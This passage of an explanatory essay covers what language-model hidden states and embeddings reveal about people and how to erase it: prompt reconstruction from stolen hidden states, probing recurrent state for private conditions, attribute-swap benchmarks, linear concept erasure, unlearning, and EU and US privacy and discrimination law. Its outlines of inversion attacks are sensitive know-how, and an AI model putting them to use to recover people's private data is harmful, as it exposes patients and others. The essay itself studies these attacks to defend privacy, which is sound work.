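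Attention makes the search much easier because each hidden state depends only on the tokens up to that point. An attacker who knows the model's weights and has the exact hidden state for every token can try each token in the vocabulary in the first position until the hidden state matches, then keep that token and move on to the second position. For a 100-token prompt and a vocabulary of 128,000, this takes at most 12.8 million tries, instead of 128,000 to the 100th power. SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, recovers the exact text in time proportional to its length.

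Dong and colleagues instead accept an approximate match. They run made-up token embeddings through the model's early layers, compare the result with the stolen hidden states, and repeatedly adjust the embeddings to shrink the difference. They then replace each embedding with the nearest real token. This process becomes unstable in deep layers, so they build each embedding from a fixed set of about 4,000 directions, which limits how it can change.

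The table shows results for short prompts on the 32-layer Llama 2 7B. The first row uses the basic method, and the others use the version for deep layers. The F1 score measures how many tokens match.

| Layer | Prompts rebuilt exactly | F1 score for tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 88% |
| 8 | 48% | 83% |
| 16 | 32% | 69% |
| 24 | 27% | 75% |
| 32 | 4% | 56% |

Long prompts were not necessarily harder to reconstruct. The attack rebuilt a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle layer of Llama 3 8B with an F1 score of 87%. Its mistakes were often near-synonyms, such as "boyfriend" for "friend", so they would seldom hide an illness or a relationship from a reader.

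The attack is weaker when the attacker doesn't know the weights. When the target was a medical model adapted from Llama 3, using the original Llama 3 to imitate it gave an F1 score of at most 43% on mental-health prompts. Training a separate model to translate hidden states into text worked better, reaching about 82% on prompts of around 1,000 tokens. But this method needs training data similar to the victim's prompts, and it failed on programming questions. Storing the model's weights at lower precision didn't prevent reconstruction, and adding noise usually ruined the model's answers before it stopped the attack.

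These attacks use a separate hidden state for every token. A search embedding compresses the whole text into one vector, but an attacker can still rebuild some short texts from it. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) attacked OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small with texts of 60 to 80 characters. They recovered 47% of health-related instructions and 25% of general ones exactly, ignoring capitals and surrounding spaces. Hospital notes are far longer, so these rates probably don't apply to them. However, an attacker can learn a diagnosis without getting every word right, and the exact-match rate doesn't count those cases.

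### Facts that stay in memory after the topic changes

Some newer models store part of a conversation in a recurrent state, a fixed-size block of numbers that is updated with each new token. An ordinary cache has separate entries for each token, but a recurrent state mixes many tokens together, so an operator can't simply delete the entries for a private fact.

Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, tested how much someone could read from a small part of a model's recurrent state. They wrote invented histories for Qwen3.5-2B, sampled 8,192 of the state's 4.7 million numbers (0.17%), and reduced each to a coarse value from 0 to 8. A linear classifier identified which of four private conditions a new person's history contained, with 84% accuracy in one run and 89% in another. Its accuracy on a second private fact was lower, at 43% and 34%.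 Chance was 25% for both facts.

The information faded, but after 24 turns about public topics the original classifier still identified the condition 42% of the time. It scored 21% on matched conversations in which the researchers had replaced the condition, so the public turns alone can't explain the result.

The state also encoded attributes of the text's author. Using comments by 300 synthetic authors, Fu and colleagues predicted age with an average error of 6.6 years for authors outside the classifier's training data, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median. Their predictions of sex, relationship status and level of education were also more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. As with the Reddit comments, the cues to these attributes were in the text itself.

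### Vectors made from text about a named person

None of these experiments tested whether an exported vector reveals a stored association with a real person's name. The hospital patients were unnamed, Fu and colleagues used synthetic authors, and the drugs and countries were in the prompts. The closest evidence is the work on members of Congress, where probes predicted politics from signals at the end of a prompt that gave only a name. A last-token vector exported from such a prompt would probably encode the politician's party too.

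A stored fact about a named person may be harder to find in an average over a long document than race was in the hospital notes, where the cues could be spread over many words. If a name appears once among 1,000 tokens, its own hidden state makes up only 0.1% of the average, although later tokens can pick up information from the name. None of these studies measured this.

However, names can have a large effect on search embeddings. *What is in a name?* (2025) found that most of the embedding models it tested placed a short story closer to a version with the opposite meaning but the same character name, Alejandro, than to the same story with different names. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) found that a language model's vectors for first names indicate the gender people usually associate with each name. An exported vector could therefore pass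 on a guess about a person based on their name, and that guess may be wrong.

Political alignment may be harder to see in the overall layout of the vectors. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), politicians' embeddings formed some small clusters by nationality but did not separate by political alignment. This doesn't contradict the results for Congress, because two politicians' embeddings can be close together overall and still differ along the direction a probe uses. Someone who only looks up a politician's nearest neighbours might therefore learn little about ideology, while someone with labelled examples could train a probe and learn much more.

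An attacker can also reconstruct text from a vector. If they recover a senator's name, they learn whom the prompt was about, and can then find facts about the senator by entering the name into their own copy of an open model or looking the senator up. The model probably stores few facts about a private patient, and the greater danger is that the attacker recovers the patient's name together with the diagnosis in the surrounding notes.

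## Separating and erasing a single attribute

A hospital or company that stores hidden states could try to remove one attribute, such as religion, and keep everything else. This does little harm to the remaining information if the model encodes religion in its own directions, but if religion shares directions with country of birth, removing one damages the other.

### Swapping one attribute between two people

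*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether researchers can change one attribute in a hidden state without changing the others. Its dataset covers cities, verbs, objects, occupations and 928 Nobel laureates, and records each laureate's gender, field, country of birth, birth year and award year. The test was run on Llama 2 7B, using the people and prompts on which the model was most accurate.

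The test relies on an operation called an interchange intervention. Take Albert Einstein (born in Germany, prize in physics) and the poet Gabriela Mistral (born in Chile, prize in literature):

1. Run the model on a sentence that mentions Mistral, and save the hidden state at the last token of her name at one layer.
2. Run the model on "Albert Einstein was born in the country of", and pause it at the same layer.
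3. Replace the part of Einstein's hidden state that supposedly encodes country of birth with the same part of Mistral's.
4. Let the model finish.

If the model now answers "Chile", that part of the hidden state affects its answers about country of birth. The researchers then make the same swap with a question about Einstein's field. The answer should still be "physics". If it becomes "literature", the swapped part also carries information about field.

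Two scores summarise many such swaps:

cause = share of swaps that change the target attribute to the other person's value

isolate = share of swaps that leave the answers about other attributes unchanged

Neither score means much alone. A swap that does nothing has an isolate score of nearly 100% and a cause score of zero.

The best method, multi-task distributed alignment search (MDAS), learns which directions to swap, adjusting them until a swap changes the target attribute and leaves the others unchanged. The table shows its results for laureates, first on people who were not in its training data and then on people who were, but in new prompts.

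| Attribute | Cause, new people | Isolate, new people | Cause, new prompts | Isolate, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 78% | 93% | 73% | 93% |
| Field | 58% | 87% | 72% | 90% |
| Country of birth | 28% | 89% | 73% | 87% |
| Award year | 4% | 84% | 27% | 80% |
| Birth year | 2% | 85% | 12% | 84% |

Gender and field separate fairly well from the other attributes. Country of birth also separates well for familiar people, but its directions carry over poorly to new people, perhaps because many countries have only a few laureates to learn from.

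Even a cruder method, which also disturbed most of the other attributes, changed the birth year in only 2% to 3% of cases, so the low cause scores for years don't show that years are entangled with other attributes. The model may get a laureate's birth year from other tokens of the name, or from later layers, in which case no edit at this token and layer would have much effect.

The scores also depend on what the method is trained to do. An earlier version, DAS, is trained only to change the target attribute, without regard to side effects. For a laureate's field, in new prompts, DAS had a cause score of 82% and an isolate score of 30%, while MDAS had a cause score of 72% and an isolate score of 90%. So the directions that best control an attribute can differ from those that leave other attributes alone. Deleting a direction for religion found with an ordinary probe is not guaranteed to leave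 other attributes intact.

Huang and colleagues also trained ordinary linear probes on the same hidden states. On new prompts about people seen in training, the probes scored 100% for every laureate attribute. On new people, they scored 93% for gender, 82% for field, 63% for country of birth, 8% for award year and 1% for birth year. The perfect scores probably come from memorisation, and the 93% is unimpressive because well over nine in ten laureates are men. The swaps are better evidence that the model encodes gender and uses it.

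### Which attributes are hard to separate

The clearest cases of entanglement come from cities. None of the five supervised methods could fully separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. The methods could separate language from continent, although those are also related.

Attributes also become easier to separate in later layers. When MDAS swapped a city's country, the isolate score rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. Erasing an attribute early therefore risks more damage to other attributes, but by later layers attention may have already copied it to other tokens.

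Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, automated the search for the right tokens and directions. A second neural network reads a description such as "the birth year of a person" and decides what to swap. On Llama 3 8B, this raised the average of the cause and isolate scores across all five kinds of entity from 76.0% to 84.7%. For laureates it hardly helped:

| Method | Cause, laureates | Isolate, laureates |
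|---|---|---|
| MDAS | 56.0% | 93.5% |
| HyperDAS | 55.4% | 95.1% |

HyperDAS chose more than one token in 53% of cases, so the last token of a name isn't always the only place worth editing. But such a flexible method can also score well without finding anything in the model. In an early setup, the second network had access to the part of the prompt that identified the queried attribute, and it learned to make no swap when that attribute wasn't the target. This raised the isolate score without separating any attributes. Sun and colleagues fixed the problem by hiding that part of the prompt, and they warn that a powerful method may add information to the model instead of revealing what is there.

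*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a broader benchmark of interpretability methods, reused only the cities and three attributes from RAVEL. Half of its swaps should change the answer and half should not, so a method whose swaps did nothing would score about 50%. At the best layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, DAS scored 83% to 85% for continent, 70% for language and 64% to 67% for country. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better overall than the individual numbers in the hidden state, which is a reason for caution about erasing a sensitive attribute by switching off a feature whose label matches it.

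Gender and country of birth are the closest these benchmarks come to sensitive attributes. The benchmarks don't cover religion, politics or health. My guess is that religion and country of birth behave somewhat like language and country, since each is a good clue to the other, but this needs testing.

### From repeated projection to equal averages

Linear concept erasure aims to prevent any linear probe from predicting an attribute. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced an early method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, removes the part of every vector that lies along the classifier's direction, and trains a new classifier on what remains. It repeats this until no linear classifier does better than guessing. In a test on vectors for single words, a linear classifier could initially separate words associated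 with men from words associated with women with perfect accuracy. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%.

Every round deletes more of the vector, including information unrelated to gender. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) deleted only one direction, found from the groups' averages. This hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as the 35 rounds had, and it disturbed the relationships between other words less.

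Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess if, and only if, every group has the same average vector. To see why equal averages are enough, suppose a probe gives each person the score a·x + b. Its average score for Catholics is then a·(average Catholic vector) + b, which equals its average score for everyone else. With the usual (convex) training losses, replacing every score in a group with the group's average never increases the total loss. Since all the groups have the same average, giving everyone that score does at least as well as the probe.

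LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible, measured by average squared distance. For a yes-or-no attribute, its formula is:

new x = x − c × [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c]

Here c is the difference between the two groups' averages, μ is the average of all the vectors, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how the vectors' entries vary together. The fraction is a single number that determines how far to move x along c.

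Belrose and colleagues tried this by erasing gender from vectors that BERT, an older language model, had computed from short biographies. A classifier's accuracy at predicting people's professions from the vectors fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between genders in how well it recognised a profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But the gap rose again to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the edited vectors, so even a clean erasure of gender doesn't guarantee that a system using the vectors will treat genders equally.

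### An example in which erasing religion damages nationality

Suppose hidden states have only two numbers. One encodes country (1 for Portugal, −1 for Denmark) and the other encodes religion (1 for Catholic, −1 for Protestant). The model keeps the two attributes completely apart, but they are correlated among the ten people in the sample:

| Group | People | Before (country, religion) | After LEACE |
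|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese Catholics | 4 | (1, 1) | (0.4, 0) |
| Portuguese Protestants | 1 | (1, −1) | (1.6, 0) |
| Danish Catholics | 1 | (−1, 1) | (−1.6, 0) |
| Danish Protestants | 4 | (−1, −1) | (−0.4, 0) |

The average Catholic is at (0.6, 1) and the average Protestant at (−0.6, −1). Setting the religion number to zero would still leave the two groups with different average country numbers, so LEACE also subtracts 0.6 times the original religion number from the country number. The average country number for Catholics becomes (4 × 0.4 − 1.6) / 5 = 0, and the Protestant average also becomes 0.

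The erasure damages the information about country. It reduces the distance between most of the Portuguese and most of the Danes from 2 to 0.8. If the country number also varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5, a cutoff at zero would put about 2% of people in the wrong country before the erasure and about 17% afterwards.

The erasure hasn't completely hidden religion either. Anyone who knows that a person is Portuguese can still tell a Catholic (0.4) from a Protestant (1.6). Anyone who doesn't know can take a positive number to mean Portuguese, guess Catholic, and be right about eight of the ten people. LEACE's guarantee still holds, because a linear probe trained to predict religion from these numbers would learn a weight of zero. The guarantee concerns the loss that such a probe minimises, so a cutoff can still be useful for guessing religion.

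*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that this conflict is unavoidable when the attribute to erase is correlated with one worth keeping. An erasure that equalises the averages overall and leaves a linear signal for the attribute worth keeping must also leave some of the erased attribute linearly readable within at least one group, such as the Portuguese.

Their alternative is to equalise the averages within each group. In the example, this would put all five Portuguese people at (1, 0.6) and all five Danes at (−1, −0.6). The vectors would still encode country, but would contain no information about religion beyond what can be inferred from country. They tested the method on vectors from chest X-rays, aiming to keep the diagnosis of a collapsed lung and hide the presence of a chest tube. It recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost with LEACE, with little or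 no extra leakage within each diagnosis.

Which version is better depends on the harm to be prevented. Erasing religion within each country is the relevant protection when the recipient already knows everyone's country, but it doesn't stop an employer from using the vectors to guess religion from country.

### What linear erasure leaves readable

A nonlinear probe can often recover an attribute that a linear one can't. In the example, Catholics are at 0.4 and −1.6 and Protestants at −0.4 and 1.6, so a probe with several cutoffs would classify all ten people correctly. In real data, a small neural network still recovered the gender associations of words with 85.0% accuracy after the 35 rounds of INLP.

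Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, compared several erasers on the same kind of word vectors and designed one that also removes nonlinear information:

| Eraser | Linear classifier | Nonlinear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| INLP | 55% | 94% |
| Their nonlinear eraser | 57% | 70% |

Their eraser helped a lot, but 70% is still well above chance. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can stop every nonlinear reader without damaging the vectors, unless someone knows in detail how the data arose.

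The guarantee also applies only to the data used to fit the eraser, and the averages will be slightly different for new people. He, Li and colleagues showed that, when the original signal is strong, the leftover difference grows with the ratio of dimensions in each vector to people in the sample. This is a serious problem for named people because a hidden state has thousands of dimensions, and even the study of Congress had labels for only a few hundred people. An eraser fitted to lawmakers may also miss what the model encodes about people with no public career.

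A single edit also does not cover the whole model. If an operator erases religion at the last token of a name at layer 10, the MLP at layer 11 may still detect the person's identity and add the religion again, and attention can bring it in from other tokens. SurfaceLoRA had a similar gap because it targeted only the last token.

Belrose and colleagues therefore also erased an attribute at every layer, a method they call concept scrubbing. Editing one layer changes the input to the next, so they fitted and applied each eraser before moving on to the following layer. Erasers fitted separately to the original model might not work when applied together.

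Belrose and colleagues tested this by erasing parts of speech, such as noun and verb. For LLaMA 7B, the loss on ordinary text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing an equal number of random directions left it at 0.69. Parts of speech matter for almost every word a model predicts, so erasing religion should raise the loss much less. They call for experiments on narrower attributes to check whether scrubbing has the effects people would expect.

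### Removing facts from the weights

All these methods edit hidden states while the model runs, so the weights still contain the facts. An operator has to apply the edit to every relevant prompt, and anyone with a copy of the original model can run it without the edit.

Unlearning changes the weights by training the model further so that it stops giving certain answers but keeps its other abilities. Every copy of the new weights includes the change. But most unlearning methods target the model's output, which can change while the hidden states stay much the same.

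*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) proved that a hidden state can encode a fact without affecting the next token. The probabilities that a model's final step produces depend only on the differences between the tokens' scores, so adding the same amount to every score leaves them unchanged. If moving the hidden state along some direction raises every token's score equally, a fact encoded along that direction has no effect on the next token. An unlearning method could therefore hide a fact by changing the final step so that the direction encoding it shifts every score equally, while leaving the hidden states as they were.

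They then measured what information remained after several leading unlearning methods on three standard benchmarks, including TOFU, which has models forget biographies of invented authors. A substantial amount of the targeted information remained in the hidden states even when the models' answers suggested that unlearning had succeeded. Simple linear tests could also miss it. One method that edits hidden states directly appeared robust under linear probes on multiple-choice questions, but a more flexible test found severe leakage.

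A model may learn to refuse only questions about João Ferreira's religion. When his name comes before the question, the model could do this entirely at later tokens, with no change in the hidden state at his name.

Methods that target the hidden states can do better. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained models to reduce the information readable at several layers at once, and this left less of it than the other methods they tested. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) compared methods on Llama 3.1 8B after each had completely suppressed the answers about 20 entities. The attributes rate, which counts related words in the hidden state, still differed between the methods. This measure is rough, but it shows that methods can suppress answers equally well and still leave different amounts of information.

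The fictional writers in TOFU are easier to forget than most real people would be, because the model learned about them from one small dataset. A well-known person appears in many documents, described in different words and alongside different people. If a model forgets that João Ferreira is a Buddhist, it may infer from his name that he is a Catholic, which he might reasonably consider worse than a correct answer.

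### Damage to facts about similar people

An unlearning method can also change what a model encodes about people who didn't ask to be forgotten. There is little direct evidence on this. The closest is from *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026), which tested a method called ERUF on Llama 3.1 8B. ERUF stopped the model from revealing the forgotten subjects in its answers. It also shifted the model's hidden states 5.9 times as far on prompts about those subjects as on generic harmless prompts.

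The change was mostly confined to its target, but results for the harmless prompts shifted too. An average over generic prompts could also hide a much larger change for a few people, such as a relative, a colleague or someone with the same surname. They are the most likely to be affected, since a model may use some of the same directions to represent them. Rohweder and colleagues suspect that their model confused the actor Barry Sobel with the rabbi Henry Sobel. If it did, training it to forget one could easily change its answers about the other.

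A developer could check for this by choosing such neighbours in advance and asking the same questions about them before and after unlearning. The developer could also ask about the forgotten person's other attributes, since someone who wants a model to forget their illness may still want it to get their profession right. The results for laureates suggest that changing one attribute often, but not always, leaves the others unchanged.

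## How data protection and discrimination law treat encoded attributes

Even if a developer trains a model never to mention João Ferreira's religion, the hidden state at his name may still encode it. The developer's compliance with data protection law then depends partly on whether that law covers the model's weights or only its answers, which European regulators disagree about. Discrimination law instead concerns how an employer or lender treated a person.

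### Does a trained model contain personal data?

The GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A person is identifiable if someone else could identify them using means reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, time and technology involved. If a model's weights meet this definition, whoever stores the model needs a legal basis for storing it, and people have rights over the data about them in the weights. If not, these rules apply only to the training data, the prompts and the answers.

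The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that weights don't meet the definition of personal data. The name Mia Müller becomes the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and none of these is information about her. The model learns that "ller" often follows "Mü", which is a fact about German rather than about her. The EU's Court of Justice has counted IP addresses, vehicle identification numbers and exam answers as personal data, but each of these refers to one person or to something connected with them. The Commissioner finds no such targeted link in a model. A model also differs from an encrypted file because no key restores the training texts.

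Researchers have extracted personal details from models, but the Commissioner doubts that this changes the legal position. Under the court's case law, a means of identification counts only if it is legal and doesn't take disproportionate effort. Extraction attacks require expertise, and confirming that an output was memorised requires access to the training data. Breaking through a developer's safeguards may also be illegal in Germany.

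The Hamburg view also has a practical advantage. If weights were personal data, anyone who downloaded an open model could have legal duties to millions of people without having a list of who they are.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national authorities, took a different position five months later. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), authorities have to judge case by case whether a model is anonymous. Two likelihoods must both be insignificant:

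- that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods
- that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to

The best argument for this test is that the legal definition covers information in any form, so it includes a phone number spread across a billion weights if a user can retrieve it with a simple question.

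The evidence on stored associations supports the Board's approach for well-known people. The Hamburg paper's technical account centres on tokens and embeddings, but subject enrichment builds on these with facts stored in the weights. Extracting such facts doesn't always require an attack. GPT-4o usually gave famous people's dates of birth correctly in response to short prompts, and anyone can check those dates without seeing the training data.

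For private people, the Hamburg view is more convincing. The same model was rarely right about ordinary participants' birth dates, and the Commissioner rightly points out that a correct output may be a coincidence. A model could therefore hold personal data about a senator and none about most of the senator's constituents. Under the Board's test, the senator's data alone would mean the model is not anonymous.

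The test covers more than a model's answers. If a probe can read a stored fact about João's religion from an open model, that should count as extraction even if the model always refuses to discuss him. A name-based guess about someone who was never in the training data wouldn't count, because the test concerns only people whose data went into the model.

Authorities within Germany also differ. The federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), warns that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word. *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), by the law firm VISCHER, takes a middle position, arguing that whether a model contains personal data depends on who writes the prompts and who can see the output. The Court of Justice had not ruled on the question when the Hamburg paper appeared, and the Board's opinion doesn't bind the Court.

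Courts have split on a similar question in copyright law, whether a trained model contains copies of its training data, though their rulings do not decide what counts as personal data. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, because the models reproduced the lyrics in response to simple prompts. That same month, the High Court in London held that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, were not an infringing copy of its training images.

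The dispute matters most when a developer has broken the law in training a model. Suppose a company trains a model on hospital records without a legal basis and sells it to an insurer. In the Hamburg Commissioner's view, the breach doesn't make the insurer's use of the model unlawful. The Board agrees only if the model is anonymous. If it isn't, the Board says authorities should consider whether the insurer appropriately checked how the developer built it. Mondaq's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* notes that the opinion doesn't cover sensitive data, profiling or automated decisions. The Board therefore didn't settle the questions that matter most for encoded attributes.

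### Sensitive facts that someone only infers

Article 9 of the GDPR bans processing sensitive data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Another exception covers facts that people have clearly made public themselves, so a database of senators' party affiliations is rarely a problem.

The Court of Justice has applied the ban to information that was implied but not stated. Case C-184/20 (2022) concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published the declarations online, including the name of each person's spouse or partner. The court held that publishing these names counted as processing sensitive data, because a reader could deduce someone's sexual orientation from their partner's name.

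*Meta Platforms* (C-252/21, 2023) concerned Meta's collection of data about people's visits to other websites and apps, some of which can reveal sensitive facts. The EU Court of Justice held that the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data applies whether or not the revealed information is correct or the company was trying to obtain it. In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), it held that an online order for pharmacy-only medicine is health data about the customer, even though the customer may be buying it for someone else.

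A wrong guess about an identifiable person is still personal data. If an employer reads in a model's output that João Ferreira is a Catholic, the statement is about him and can affect him whatever his religion. The Court of Justice of the EU held in *Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017) that an examiner's comments are the candidate's personal data, so the term covers opinions as well as facts. The right to have inaccurate data corrected would also make little sense if inaccurate data weren't personal data.

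These rulings could apply to incidental encoding, since a lack of intent is no defence. Taken literally, though, they would make almost all data about people sensitive, including any customer list, because many surnames suggest an ethnicity. The court has not set a clear threshold for how reliable an inference must be.

It is also unclear whether the difficulty of the inference matters. Anyone could read the Lithuanian declarations, but reading religion from a hidden state requires the vector and a trained probe, and a model normally discards the vector soon after answering. A court could reasonably treat such a vector differently from one that a company stores and uses to sort people by religion. For stored vectors, another part of *Meta Platforms* may matter. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the ban covers the whole set if it contains even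 one sensitive item. A hidden state that encodes someone's job and religion in overlapping directions seems similar to such a set.

### When the recipient of a vector can't identify anyone

Companies often replace names with codes before they share data, a practice called pseudonymisation. The leading case is *EDPS v SRB*, which the Court of Justice decided in September 2025. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from shareholders and creditors. It sent some of these to the consultancy Deloitte with codes instead of names, and kept the key linking the codes to people. The EU's data protection supervisor objected that the agency hadn't told people that Deloitte would receive their comments.

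According to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025), the court held that the comments related to their authors because they expressed personal opinions, and that the duty to inform people depends on whether the organisation collecting the data can identify them. The agency could identify the authors, so it couldn't rely on Deloitte's inability to do so. But coded data may not be personal data for a recipient, depending on circumstances such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data*. The case arose under the separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data the same way as the GDPR.

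If a hospital sends a search company one averaged vector per patient, labelled with a code, the vectors remain personal data for the hospital, which has to tell patients about the recipient. The vectors might not be personal data for the company if it has no realistic way to link them to anyone, even though a probe could predict each patient's sex from them almost perfectly.

The answer could change if the hospital sent a hidden state for every token. A company that also had the model's weights might be able to reconstruct the prompt, including any name in it. The legal status of the vectors would then depend on what attacks exist and how much they cost. A newly published attack could make a file personal data for a company that had lawfully treated it as anonymous.

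### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. One would have changed the definition of personal data so that information isn't necessarily personal for one organisation merely because another can identify the person it describes. Others would have made it easier to use personal data, including some sensitive data, for AI.

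The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. It rejected the new definition, and the European data protection authorities had also objected to it, according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) gives the main points of the Council's text:

| Subject | Current GDPR | Council's position |
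|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Information about an identified or identifiable person | Unchanged |
| Coded data | No separate rule on recipients, but *EDPS v SRB* applies | New Article 25a: not personal for a third party that can't identify the person |
| Personal data used for AI | Companies may rely on a "legitimate interest" if it outweighs people's own interests | New Article 88bis confirms this for developing and running AI |
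| Sensitive data left in training data | No specific exception | Allowed if incidental, with a duty to delete what the company finds |

If deletion isn't technically possible, the company would have to keep the sensitive data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. This duty is aimed at disclosure, so a model could still encode João's religion as long as nobody outside the company learned it, and the duty wouldn't by itself stop the model from using it in a decision. It is unclear whether a successful probe would count as finding sensitive data, or whether releasing a model's weights would count as passing that data on.

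The privacy group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that Article 88bis would automatically put AI companies' interests above people's rights, and that its safeguards merely repeat existing duties. KIberblick, however, reads the article as keeping the balancing test, because that test is part of the legal basis the article refers to. EU governments have changed course. In April they opposed the Commission's version of the article, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported.

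None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*), and negotiations with the Council can start only after that.

### Access, correction and erasure

The GDPR gives people the right to see their personal data, to have errors corrected and, in many cases, to have the data erased. A company can look up a person's record in a database, but a language model has no such record, as complaints about ChatGPT have shown.

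Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. This was false, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to the Norwegian data protection authority that OpenAI had broken the GDPR's rule that personal data must be accurate. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust the model, and to fine the company.

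By then OpenAI had connected ChatGPT to web search, and its answers no longer described Holmen as a murderer. This change came from a product update, not from a regulator's order. noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model. But the model may have generated the false claim while producing its answer, without ever having stored a link between Holmen and a murder. In that case, there was no particular fact to delete.

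An earlier noyb complaint, from 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date, and that blocking it would also block everything else about the person. Blocking a name also affects other people who share it. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT stopped whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue because ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery.

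Defamation claims have different requirements. In 2023 ChatGPT told a journalist that Mark Walters, an American radio host, had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025. The judge found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact, partly because OpenAI had warned about errors. The judge also found that Walters had shown neither fault by OpenAI nor any damage. The GDPR's accuracy rule doesn't require proof of damage, and noyb argues that a warning can't replace accuracy.

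A company's obligations when someone requests access, correction or erasure depend on whether the model's weights contain personal data, which is disputed. In the Hamburg Commissioner's view, these rights cover only a system's inputs and outputs, so a reliable filter could be enough. If the weights do contain personal data, a filter leaves it in place, and unlearning may too. Retraining without the texts about João would be expensive and wouldn't stop the model from inferring his religion from his name.

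The right of access is also hard to fulfil. A company can search its training data and chat logs for João Ferreira's name, but it would have to prompt the model to find out what the weights hold about him, and different wordings can produce different answers. João would also have to supply details that distinguish him from others with the same name. Under the GDPR, most of a person's rights over their data don't apply when a company can't identify them, unless they provide the missing information.

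### Discrimination law and automated hiring

An employer doesn't break discrimination law merely because its hiring model encodes race. Erasing race from the model's vectors doesn't guarantee compliance either, since decisions based on the remaining information may still put one group at a disadvantage.

The EU's Race Equality Directive (2000/43) bans two kinds of discrimination in employment. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral-looking rule that puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Neither requires intent. Once a claimant has shown facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none.

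A claimant doesn't need to have the protected attribute to bring a discrimination claim. In *CHEZ* (C-83/14, 2015), an electricity company had mounted meters out of reach in a mainly Roma district of a Bulgarian town. The Court of Justice held that a shopkeeper in the district could rely on the Race Equality Directive although she wasn't Roma. By similar reasoning, an employer could hardly defend a rejection by showing that its model had inferred the wrong ethnicity for the applicant.

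In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans both disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of race, sex or another protected attribute, and disparate impact. An employer is liable for disparate impact if a practice excludes one group disproportionately and isn't job-related and necessary for the business. In 1978 federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for spotting this, which compares the groups' selection rates:

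ratio = lower selection rate / higher selection rate

A ratio below 0.8 suggests a problem. Suppose, as before, that a model invites 62% of Black candidates and 50% of white candidates. The ratio is 50/62, or 0.81, so the model narrowly passes. If the model were stricter and invited 30% and 18%, the gap would still be 12 points but the ratio would be 0.6. A model that passes can still be unlawful, because a court can also consider whether a smaller difference is statistically significant.

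The rule of thumb also doesn't cover disparate treatment. If résumés differ only in the name and the model invites more candidates from one racial group, race itself may have changed the decisions. Title VII protects white and male applicants too, and in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) the Supreme Court held that they don't face a higher burden of proof. This matters because the models in the résumé experiments favoured Black and female candidates. But disparate treatment normally requires intent, and it is unclear whose intent counts if neither the employer nor the software company wanted the model to use race.

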